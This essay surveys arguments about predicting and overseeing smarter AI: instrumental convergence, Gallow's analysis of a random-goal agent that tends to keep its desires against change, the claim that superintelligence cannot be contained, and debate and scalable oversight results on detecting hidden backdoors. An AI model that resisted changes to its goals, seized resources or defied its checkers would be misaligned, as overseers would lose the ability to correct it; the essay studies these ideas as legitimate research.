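Stephen Omohundro made an early version of the argument in 2008. In Bostrom's version, some intermediate goals would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations. The more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to notice this. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue these intermediate goals, and we can predict as much while knowing almost nothing about what they ultimately want. Bostrom gives five examples, each with exceptions:

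| Intermediate goal | Why it usually helps | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | The agent can go on working towards its final goal | Copies of the agent can do the work instead |
| Keeping its final goals | Its future self will want what it wants now | Adopting a new goal would make its promises credible |
| Better reasoning and more knowledge | It will make better decisions | It can get reliable advice more cheaply |
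| Better technology | It gets more out of the same inputs | Developing or learning the technology costs too much |
| More resources | It can build, compute and defend more | Rivals already hold them, or they cost too much to get |

Even a modest final goal might not limit how many resources an agent seeks. Suppose an agent's goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips, and it has made them. It can still use extra resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check is worth less than the last, but if checking has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it will keep checking.

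The same reasoning works backwards, from a machine to what its parts do. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's example of people who find a giant alien machine containing superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently, and that something intelligent designed them, without knowing what the electricity was for.

Bostrom cautioned that instrumental convergence doesn't make an agent's behaviour easy to predict. We may be able to predict that a superintelligence will seek resources, but not how, since it might use methods that would never occur to us, or even undiscovered physics. He also thought competition between equally powerful agents would complicate the argument in ways nobody fully understood.

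### What if the goals really are random?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would be valuable to have to what it would be rational to pursue. This matters to a forecaster, who needs to know what an agent will pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail.

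Gallow tests this with a superintelligence called Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. Sia gives every possible world W a number, D(W), which is higher the more it likes that world. We treat these numbers as random. They have the same average for every world, are as likely to fall above it as below it by any given amount, and are independent, so learning how much Sia likes one world tells us nothing about the others. Sia then chooses the act A with the highest expected utility,

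EU(A) = Σ D(W) · P_A(W),

where P_A(W) is the probability that world W will result if Sia does A.

Gallow proves that Sia, an agent with random desires, is exactly as likely to prefer any one act as any other, such as seizing a power station or leaving it alone. This is the core of his case against Bostrom, but he finds that random desires do produce three biases.

One is towards acts that leave less to chance. If the numbers D(W) come from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, our uncertainty about EU(A) has a standard deviation of

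σ √(Σ P_A(W)²).

The standard deviation of an act's expected value to Sia is σ if the act has a certain result, but only about 0.71σ if it is a coin toss between two results, because a result Sia likes may be offset by one it dislikes. The certain act is therefore more likely than a coin toss to be Sia's favourite, and also more likely to be its least favourite. If Sia chooses between one certain result and two coin tosses, with five different results in all, it will choose the certain result about 37 per cent of the time and each coin toss about 32 per cent.

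Sia is also biased towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose it can either take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for one of nine others on later days. Today's prize has a one in ten chance of being its favourite, so Sia will wait nine times out of ten.

The remaining bias is towards Sia keeping its desires, as Bostrom predicted. Suppose Sia will later choose between a and b, and that changing its desires now would make it choose a. If it keeps its desires, it will get whichever of the two worlds it prefers. If it changes them, it will get a third world, where it chooses a with different desires, and it may like this world more or less than the one where it chooses a with its current desires. Sia is therefore comparing the better of two worlds with a single world. If the values it assigns to the three worlds are random, keeping its desires is the better choice two times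 out of three.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. The bias towards further choices can make an agent more likely to risk its survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Other things being equal, this bias makes Sia more likely to play. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either.

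These results depend heavily on treating desires as random, and most random desires hardly resemble goals. Sia might love a world with 100 paperclips, hate one with 101, and care more about which button it pressed than about either. Bostrom had in mind agents that want to make paperclips or calculate digits of π, for which extra resources nearly always help. If we expect goals like these, we should expect more resource-seeking than Gallow does. He warns that such expectations may just project human desires onto an alien mind. As a counterexample, he describes an agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, which would be foolish to stop and gather resources.

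Gallow sets aside the objection that training an agent for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task. The objection matters for real systems because companies train AI agents to finish tasks, so the agents' goals, if they have any, are unlikely to be random. It isn't obvious whether such training makes them more likely to seek resources. An agent trained on long projects may learn that more computing power helps, while one trained to work quickly and at low cost may learn to do without it.

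### Strength, promotion and timing

An agent might want power without wanting it very much. In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that states seek power but don't always obliterate their competitors, perhaps because they care at least a little about the people who live in those competing states. Predicting that an AI system will seek some power therefore doesn't justify predicting that it will destroy humanity to get more.

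In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means for an act to "promote" a goal. One kind of account says that the act makes success more probable than some alternative would, so the answer depends on which alternative is used. Gathering money may improve the milk-fetcher's chances compared with doing nothing, but not compared with going straight to the shop. Another account is based on how well the act fits the goal. Sharadin argues that neither supports the dangerous form of instrumental convergence.

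There is also a dispute about whether a rational agent must protect its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that it needn't. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to do what its goals require. One reply to *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* is that people will probably build AI systems that judge the whole future by their present values. It writes such a system's aim as

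E[Σ V_t0(s_t)],

the expected total value of all future states s_t, where V_t0 stands for the values that the system has now. Such an agent will resist a change to its values if it expects the change to lead to states that it now considers worse. Gallow's calculation also has Sia judge the future by its present desires, so his third bias seems to depend on the same assumption. Whether real systems will fit it is a question about how people build them, and the concept of rationality can't settle it.

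### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares are much more confident in *Hard Calls and Easy Calls* and the book it supplements, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They distinguish forecasts that nobody can make reliably from forecasts that follow from a few well-understood facts. For example, nobody can predict which lottery ticket will win, but it is easy to predict that any given ticket won't. Similarly, we can be certain that an ice cube will melt in hot water even though we can't track its molecules.

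In a passage from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quoted in an online *Book Review*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they don't know when the world will end or what the headlines about AI will be in two years. But they think that, with enough background knowledge and careful reasoning, it can be easy to predict what would happen to everyone if superintelligence "gets built anytime soon". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they predict that people would lose control of it by default.

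The distinction is sound, as we can bet on Deep Blue to win without knowing its next move. We can also predict that an ice cube will melt, because nearly every way its molecules can move leads to that result, and long experience confirms it. But nobody has experience of superintelligence, so the case for calling its outcome easy to predict has to rest on argument. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* complains that the book relies on thought experiments and "unexamined premises" where it needs extraordinary evidence. Kraus (2025) makes a milder version of the complaint in its title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

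If Yudkowsky and Soares used the word "easy" as a reason to believe the forecast, they would be assuming what they need to prove. They can fairly reply that it describes their conclusion, and that the rest of the book argues for it. In that case, their confidence should depend on the whole chain of argument. Suppose the chain has four steps: the machine ends up with goals its makers didn't intend, those goals leave no room for people, it pursues them without limit, and nobody can stop it. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. That would be a terrifying forecast, but nobody would call it easy. (Catastrophe might also come about in some other way, so the total risk could be higher.)

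Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, makes a further complaint. The title of *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, an annotated copy of its reply to those critics, suggests that no evidence could count against such forecasts. Mechanize has an obvious interest in the matter, and the complaint seems too strong, because experiments on less capable systems can test some steps in the argument behind them. But nobody can check the forecast itself until someone builds a superintelligence, and if the forecast is right, it will then be too late to act on the result.

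### Knowing a description of the future

Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that even if the track hypothesis were true and we knew which value would win, we might still know very little about the future. If the winning value were pleasure, we could predict that the universe would contain as much pleasure as possible, but we might be unable to work out which physical arrangement would produce the most. We wouldn't know whether it would include planets, or anything we would recognise as a person.

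Even a complete physical description of a world of superhuman beings might not tell us what it would be like to live there. Bostrom accepted that in this sense such beings might be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but he thought we could usefully predict much of what they would do. Similarly, people who decide to have a child can often predict that they will come to love it for its own sake, even if they don't much like children now and have little idea what that love will feel like.

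## What does the theory of computation rule out?

Some of the limits that Nielsen took from computer science apply to every agent, however clever. The best known come from results in the 1930s, which showed that a forecaster with a program's complete code and exact input may still be unable to work out what the program will do. Yampolskiy and others cite these results as reasons to think that AI is unpredictable.

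### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936, Alan Turing proved by contradiction that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever.

1. Suppose a program D always gives the right answer.
2. Write a program G that reads the text of any program and asks D whether that program would stop if it were given its own text. G then does the opposite of what D predicts. It runs forever if D says "stops", and stops if D says "runs forever".
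3. Give G its own text. If D says that G will stop, G runs forever. If D says that G will run forever, G stops.
4. D is wrong either way, so D can't exist.

*Diagonalisation* means building a system that consults a prediction of its own behaviour and does the opposite, as G does.

You can find out that a program stops by running it until it does, but waiting can never prove that a program runs forever. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. A beginner could read this program, but knowing whether it will ever open the safe would require settling Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted in more than 280 years. They have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸.

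In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to nearly every question about a program's behaviour. Under Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its input-output behaviour has a given *non-trivial* property, meaning one that some programs have and others don't. Suppose a procedure could tell, for any program, whether it will ever print a swear word. To find out whether a given program stops, you could suppress its output and add a final instruction to print a swear word. The modified program prints the word exactly when the original stops, so the procedure would solve the halting problem. The same argument works for other non-trivial properties if you replace the swearing with a suitable behaviour.

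Rice's theorem doesn't cover a program's length, or whether it finishes within 100 steps, both of which are easy to check. It also allows certainty about individual programs. Yampolskiy quotes the researchers Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, who wrote that Turing and Alonzo Church had shown that it is impossible to ensure an algorithm has certain properties without running it. This overstates the result, because a reader can be sure that a program won't open a safe if it contains no instruction that opens one. Even running the Goldbach program may not give an answer, because you might wait forever.

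### Does this make a superintelligence uncontainable?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian, Rahwan and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known application of these theorems to AI. It considers a checker that examines a machine's program and its input, which may be as complex as the state of the world, and always correctly determines whether running the program will harm people. To show that no such checker can exist, the paper describes a program called HaltHarm, which runs an arbitrary program in isolation and, if that program stops, carries out an instruction that harms people. A perfect harm checker could therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The paper concludes that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible.

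The proof is valid, but it doesn't depend on how intelligent the program or its checker is. HaltHarm runs whatever program it receives and has a harmful instruction at the end, and the theorem applies equally to spreadsheet macros. A superintelligent checker couldn't solve the halting problem for every program either. The theorem therefore doesn't show that weaker agents have any special difficulty predicting stronger ones.

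Alfonseca and colleagues applied the theorem to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge disputed this assumption in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER pointed out that a person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but we hardly call people "unpredictable in principle" for that reason. Engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and they need to know about the particular system they have built. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER added that a program may be hard to predict in practice even if no theorem shows that it is.

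I think CSER is right about the theorem's scope, although some machines do fit the assumption. If an AI agent runs whatever code its users supply, no checker can determine for every possible input whether the agent will do harm. But its operators don't need to predict what the code will do to stop it after an hour, or to block a harmful instruction when it is about to run.

Alfonseca and colleagues conceded that a checker with a very small error rate might be good enough, and that formal verification, which proves that programs have desired properties, works for restricted kinds of program such as those that schedule trains. They argued that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless against epidemics or poverty. That may be true, but it is a claim about engineering that their theorem doesn't support.

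No general procedure can identify *busy beavers*, but people can learn a lot about particular cases. A busy beaver is a simple machine that, among those with the same number of internal states, makes the most marks on a blank tape before stopping. Alfonseca and colleagues used busy beavers as an example in 2021 and wrote that about 40 five-state machines still hadn't been proved to run forever. In 2024, an online collaboration settled all the five-state cases and proved that no five-state machine can beat the champion discovered in 1989, which runs for 47,176,870 steps. The six-state cases are still open.

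Alfonseca and colleagues claimed that, because of Rice's theorem, we may be unable to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, replied that the theorem covers only the outputs a machine gives for its inputs. If ChatGPT had taken a year over each answer, people would probably have thought it less intelligent, even if the answers were the same. Containment may also depend on what happens inside the machine. A machine might write a secret in its memory, erase it and then give an innocent answer, but anyone watching the memory would learn the secret. Fox concluded that nobody has proved intelligence or containment undecidable, though he suspects that containment is.

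This is a good objection to the claim about recognising superintelligence, but it is weaker against the HaltHarm proof, which doesn't use Rice's theorem. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) still applies the theorem to AI, on the ground that safety depends on what a system does and not on its source code. That may answer Fox's objection for many kinds of safety, but it doesn't answer CSER's point about particular programs.

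### Predictors with a deadline

Real computers are finite, so in principle the halting problem can be solved for each of them. A machine with m bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2^m possible states. If it hasn't stopped after 2^m steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. But even 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, so running the machine for that many steps would take too long to be practical.

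It is more practical to ask whether a program will open the safe within T steps, for example within an hour. A forecaster can always answer this by running the program for an hour in a place where it can't do any damage. Is there a method that is always right but faster? Pérez-Acle shows that there isn't, by adapting a classic argument from the theory of computing time. For any fast predictor D, someone can write a program that does the following:

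1. It obtains a copy of its own text, which a theorem of Stephen Kleene's guarantees that a program can do.
2. It runs D on this text, and asks whether the program will open the safe within T steps.
3. It opens the safe if D says no, and does nothing if D says yes.

If D answers early enough for the program to act on the answer before the deadline, D is wrong. A predictor that is always correct therefore needs at least about T/c steps on this program, which is roughly as long as watching it run. The constant c allows for the extra work of running D inside another program.

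Pérez-Acle tried the construction on eight predictors with deadlines of 8 to 1,024 steps. With a deadline of 1,024 steps, one predictor watched the program for 512 steps, found nothing wrong and, at step 513, predicted that it would not open the safe. The program opened it at step 515. Other predictors searched the program's text for the forbidden instruction, judged the program by its length or flipped a coin. Each was wrong at every deadline about the program written against it. Only the predictor that watched the whole time was always right.

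A similar limit applies to memory. A predictor that is always right about programs with m bits of memory must itself use more than m − c bits, where c depends on the length of the predictor's code.

Such programs seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Testing each program for only eight steps missed none of the unsafe programs with four instructions, but 30.2 per cent of those with 24. Testing for 128 steps missed none at any length. These rates can't be applied to AI systems, because random programs are too unlike the ones that people write or train.

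### How complex must a predictor be?

A predictor can also fail because it is too simple. Shane Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, isolated this problem by giving predictors unlimited time, memory and data. In his setup, a program generates a sequence of 0s and 1s, and a predictor guesses each digit from the ones before it. The predictor *learns* the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg defined the complexity K of a sequence as the length of the shortest program that produces it, and the complexity of a predictor as the length of the shortest program that implements it.

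For every predictor p, there is a binary sequence that p always gets wrong. Each digit is the opposite of what p predicts from the digits before it. A program that generates this sequence needs only p and a short instruction to reverse each prediction, so the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) + c, where c is a small constant.

Now suppose that p can learn every sequence with a complexity of n or less. The sequence that defeats p can't be one of them, so its complexity is more than n. It follows that n < K(p) + c, or

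K(p) > n − c.

A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must therefore be at least roughly that complex itself. Legg also proved that it needn't be much more complex.

Making the guesses random doesn't solve the problem, because the program can estimate which digit p is less likely to guess and write that one. Stating probabilities doesn't solve it either. Legg notes that the statistician Philip Dawid had already shown that every forecasting system is badly calibrated on some sequences. For example, if it rained whenever the forecast gave less than a 50 per cent chance of rain, and stayed dry otherwise, it would rain on every day given a 30 per cent chance and on no day given a 70 per cent chance.

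Legg's theorem is about predicting *every* sequence up to some complexity, so a simple predictor may still be able to predict a particular complex sequence. If a sequence starts with a billion random digits and then continues with nothing but zeros, a predictor that always predicts 0 will be right about every digit after the first billion, even though the sequence is vastly more complex than the predictor. Complexity in this sense is also different from capability. A program that plays perfect chess by examining every possible continuation would fit on a page, so it is simple by Legg's measure, but it would take far too long to choose its first move.

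Legg proved that one short predictor can learn any sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, which covers practically everything a real machine could keep producing. After seeing n digits, this predictor runs every program up to n digits long for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, then uses one that matches the digits so far to guess the next. After 100 digits, its next guess could take about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps, so the obstacle in such cases is computing time, not the predictor's complexity. Legg points out that his argument also works for measures of complexity that include computing time, since reversing a guess takes almost no time.

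### Predicting the whole without the details

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, thinks many systems in nature are *computationally irreducible*. There is no faster way to find out what such a system will be doing after a million steps than to work through every step. With a clock, by contrast, you can work out where the hands will be in a million minutes using simple arithmetic. Yampolskiy cites Wolfram's idea as a reason to think nobody can predict a program's complex behaviour without running it.

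Wolfram's main examples are *cellular automata*. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, and a rule gives a new value for each combination, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. Some produce patterns that look random, and Rule 110 can simulate any computer.

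In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for a way to predict these automata without following every cell. They grouped the cells into blocks and replaced each block with a single symbol, a form of *coarse-graining*. They then searched for a new rule that predicts the symbols. For blocks of N cells, running the original rule for N steps and then coarse-graining should give the same result as coarse-graining first and then running the new rule for one step.

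They found a rule of this kind for 240 of the 256 automata. Rule 146, for example, produces a pattern that looks random. But if you divide its cells into groups of three, and write 1 for a group only when all three cells are 1, the summary follows rule 128, in which a cell stays 1 only if it and both neighbours are 1. A run of 1s in the summary therefore loses a symbol at each end at every step. A run of 11 symbols disappears after six steps of the summary, or 18 of the original, and you can work this out without following the individual cells.

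The evidence that irreducible systems can be predicted is weaker than this example suggests, because nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules for which Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of such a proof, and the predictable summary they found for it is trivial, since it shows only that the pattern 01010 never appears after the start. They also couldn't tell whether they failed to find summaries for the 16 remaining automata because none exist or because their computers were too slow.

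The melting ice cube is a more familiar case of coarse-graining. *Prediction* (2010) notes that physicists avoid computational irreducibility by seeking only approximate answers.

Israeli and Goldenfeld could try many summaries and keep whichever was predictable. People who want to know whether an AI system will hurt anyone have less freedom, because they have already chosen their question. Some facts about the system will probably be predictable even if its details aren't, but whether it will hurt anyone may not be one of them.

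### Which of these limits matters to a weaker forecaster?

All the impossibility proofs work by finding a difficult case in a huge class of programs. They show that a method that must handle the whole class will fail on some program in it, but the method may still work on the system you care about.

Engineers can also build systems that avoid the cases that are hard to check. The core of the Linux operating system accepts certain small add-on programs only if an automatic checker can prove them safe, so it must reject some safe ones. To see how many safe programs such caution can exclude, Pérez-Acle tested a crude rule on machines small enough to classify exactly. The rule, which accepts a machine only if it contains no forbidden action, accepted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3 per cent of those with five.

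The wording of a requirement also affects whether observation can confirm that a program meets it. An observer can confirm from a short record that a program asked for permission before its first change, but cannot confirm from any record of its behaviour so far that it will never delete a file.

Large neural networks are harder to check in this way because nobody designs them to be easy to prove things about. A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each word it writes, so it will always finish the word. But in general, the only known way to find out exactly which word it will write is to do the arithmetic.

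The result about deadlines comes closest to a real limit on weaker forecasters, because it compares the predictor's resources with the system's. The halting problem limits strong and weak forecasters alike, and Legg's theorem compares complexity, which isn't the same as ability. Under the deadline result, a system that can run its forecaster's method with time to spare can do the opposite of whatever the method predicts, and a slower forecaster can't do the same to the system. Such a forecaster could be wrong every time, whereas under the copying argument a weak player might still predict 39 of a grandmaster's 40 moves.

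To defy a forecast it hasn't heard, the system needs the forecaster's method or a good model of it, so that it can work out the prediction for itself. Keeping the method secret may therefore help, but keeping only the forecast secret won't. The program that beat KataGo at Go had access to its opponent's method, since it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

The system also needs a reason to defy the forecast. Deep Blue could have defied a prediction that it would move a knight by making an equally good bishop move, but defying a prediction that it would win would have meant not winning. A system therefore usually has less reason to defy predictions about its goals than predictions about its individual moves. The exceptions are systems that gain by being mispredicted, such as a poker player who bluffs, or a program that can reach its goal only if a checker wrongly passes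 it as safe.

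## Can a reasoner trust a stronger one without foreseeing its actions?

Deep Blue's programmers approved a machine whose moves they couldn't predict. An AI system that designed a more capable successor, as Good imagined, would have to do the same. By Vinge's principle, it couldn't consider each of the successor's future actions individually, so it would have to reason about "whatever action the successor takes". Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called this kind of reasoning *Vingean reflection* in a 2015 paper of that title.

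Fallenstein and Soares noted that the standard model of rational choice does not allow an agent to trust a stronger one without foreseeing its actions. An agent that maximises expected utility, like Gallow's Sia, has to work out the consequences of each act, and the consequences of switching on a successor include everything the successor might do. Fallenstein and Soares therefore studied agents that rely on formal proofs, because one proof can cover cases that nobody has listed. For example, you can prove that any two even numbers have an even sum without adding up every pair.

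### The Löbian obstacle

Imagine a robot that runs a chemical plant. It has a fixed set of axioms, T, which cover arithmetic and the workings of the plant, and it takes an action only after finding a proof from T that the action is safe. The robot designs a faster robot with the same axioms and the same rule, and tries to approve it with this argument:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved from T that the action is safe.
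2. If T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes will be safe.

The robot can confirm step 1 by reading the successor's program. It relies on proofs from T whenever it acts, and switching on a successor is an action, so it also has to prove step 2 from T. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that it can't, even though step 2 seems harmless for a robot that already risks the plant on such proofs.

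Löb's theorem applies to any theory T that includes basic arithmetic. Write □φ for "T proves φ". If T proves □φ → φ, which means "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ itself. One way to show this uses Kurt Gödel's discovery that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ.
2. Make a new theory, T*, by adding "φ is false" to the axioms of T. It follows from step 1 that T* proves "T doesn't prove φ".
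3. If T doesn't prove φ, adding "φ is false" to T can't cause a contradiction. So T* proves that T* is consistent.
4. By Gödel's result, T* must be inconsistent.
5. Since adding "φ is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

Let φ be "opening valve 9 is safe". The robot can prove step 2 of its argument for valve 9 only if T proves that opening valve 9 is safe. To prove step 2 for every action, it would need T to prove that every action is safe, including those that would blow up the plant. In effect, the robot has to prove the successor's actions safe one at a time, which is the work it built the successor to do.

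The successor's speed makes no difference, and the robot couldn't approve an exact copy of itself either. The difficulty comes from self-reference, as with the halting problem, and affects strong and weak reasoners alike.

### What the remedies cost

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent *tiles* if it can approve successors of the same design, which can in turn approve their own.

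The simplest remedy is to give the parent stronger axioms than its successor. Let T₁ be T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can complete the argument above for a successor that uses T. An agent with ten such layers can start a line of ten successors, but the last can't approve even a copy of itself. Each successor may be faster than its parent, but it can prove less because its axioms are weaker.

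Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that technical devices can keep the line of successors from running out, though they thought this only partly solved the underlying puzzle. One device, due to Fallenstein, is a kind of countdown. Each robot must prove that the plant will be safe for the next κ steps, where κ is a whole number that the axioms don't specify. If the successor has such a proof, the parent's axioms let it conclude only that the plant will be safe for κ − 1 steps after the handover. The parent checks the first step itself, which brings the total back to κ, so parent and successor can use the same axioms. However, the guarantee covers any finite period but not an unlimited one, so it suits goals like avoiding an explosion better than goals like finishing a job some day.

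Too much trust causes a different problem, which Fallenstein and Soares described in 2014 as the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose a robot has to make sure that somebody presses a button, but the day doesn't matter. It reasons that it can leave the job to tomorrow's robot, because that robot will act only on a proof that somebody will press the button. Tomorrow's robot reasons the same way about the day after. Every robot has what looks like a proof that somebody will press the button, so none of them presses it.

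Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to act on proofs alone, and today's AI systems don't. Stuart Armstrong had already noted that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would approve their successors. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketched some basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

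### Trusting one's own later beliefs

A chess player about to spend an hour studying a position can't prove that the resulting judgement will be right, but can reasonably expect it to be better than a first impression. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm with this kind of trust in its own later judgements. The algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what a program will output, before it has had time to prove them or run the program. It then revises the probabilities day by day.

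The algorithm works like a betting market. The price of a share in a statement is the statement's current probability, and the share pays 1 if the statement turns out to be true. The traders are programs that run reasonably fast and look for patterns in the prices. A *logical inductor* sets prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If it kept giving a 40 per cent chance of stopping to programs of a kind that always stop, a trader could make unlimited profits by continuing to buy those shares.

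Suppose a fast program writes out an endless list of provable statements, and their proofs quickly become too long for anyone to find in time. A logical inductor still gives the nth statement a probability on day n that approaches 1 as n grows. If no fast program can find a pattern in very distant digits of π, as is probably the case, the inductor gives each of the ten possible digits a probability close to 10 per cent. Savage's gambler could so bet sensibly on a remote digit of π without computing it.

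A logical inductor also trusts its later beliefs. Roughly, for a later day m,

P_today(φ | P_m(φ) > p) ≳ p.

As *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains, if the reasoner is told that it will later give φ a probability above p, it now gives φ a probability of at least p. It needn't know which way its opinion will move. Suppose it thinks that more thought has a two in three chance of making it 90 per cent confident that White wins a position, and a one in three chance of ruling out a win. Its present probability that White wins should then be about ⅔ × 0.9, or 60 per cent. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the reasoner never claims to be certain that its later beliefs are true.

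The symbol ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero over time", and the theorem gives no estimate of how long that will take. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* considers one more trader each day from an endless list. If only the billionth trader can detect a certain pattern, the prices may not reflect that pattern for at least a billion days. Each day's calculation is also far too slow to be practical.

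The later reasoner in the theorem is the same algorithm after more computation. A stronger system built by someone else may work quite differently, so the theorem gives no reason to trust it. The theorem also concerns only beliefs, and a system with accurate beliefs may still have goals you don't share.

### Checking instead of foreseeing

It may take you several minutes to find two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633, but you can check in seconds that 89 and 97 work. Fallenstein and Soares used the same asymmetry when they considered agents made of two parts. A complicated *suggester* proposes actions along with proofs that they are safe, and a simple *verifier* allows an action only if its proof is correct. The verifier doesn't need a model of the suggester's reasoning.

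Computer scientists discovered in the 1980s that a weak verifier can check many more claims if it can ask questions. Suppose you are colour-blind and a friend claims that two balls, which look identical to you, are red and green. You hold them behind your back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, bring them back out, and ask your friend whether you swapped them. If the balls are identical, your friend can only guess, and has about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. This method, called an *interactive proof*, can convince you that the balls are different colours even though you never see the difference.

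In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that a fast verifier that can make random choices can check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve in a reasonable amount of memory, however long the solution takes to find. For many board games with a reasonable limit on their length, this means the verifier can learn who would win from a given position without foreseeing the moves. The method turns the claim into equations between polynomials and tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 100 agree at no more than 100 points, so a false equation tested at a point chosen at random from a billion has at most a one in ten million chance of passing.

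Few questions about what an AI system should do can be turned into polynomials. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a looser method, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. When one makes a false claim, the other asks for the reasons behind it, attacks the weakest one, and continues until the disagreement is down to a single point the judge can check. In theory, with perfect debaters, a fast judge can settle the same large class of problems as in Shamir's result.

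A dishonest debater can split a false claim into hundreds of plausible parts, and an honest but imperfect opponent may know that one of them is wrong but be unable to find it. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a solution in which one system breaks the claim into parts and the other gives each part a probability, so it doesn't have to identify the false one. They proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent. But the proof assumes that the argument is stable, which roughly means that tiny changes in those probabilities don't change its conclusion.

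Evidence from actual models is less encouraging. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues gave AI models separate Elo ratings for overseeing other models and for getting past an overseer. They estimated that an overseer would succeed against a system about 400 points stronger roughly 52 per cent of the time in a debate game, but only about 10 per cent when it had to find a backdoor hidden in code.

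### The 722 manuscripts

Checking works best in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they contain 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model tried roughly 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, although Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third.

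Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in steps so small that a computer can check every one. A short piece of code called the kernel checks them, and it applies the same test whether a student or a superhuman machine found the proof.

One of the manuscripts proves that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers occur, lie outside a region that nobody had been able to exclude before. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement of the result takes only nine lines and uses an existing definition of the function. A mathematician who could never have found the proof can read those nine lines to understand the result and rely on the kernel to check the proof.

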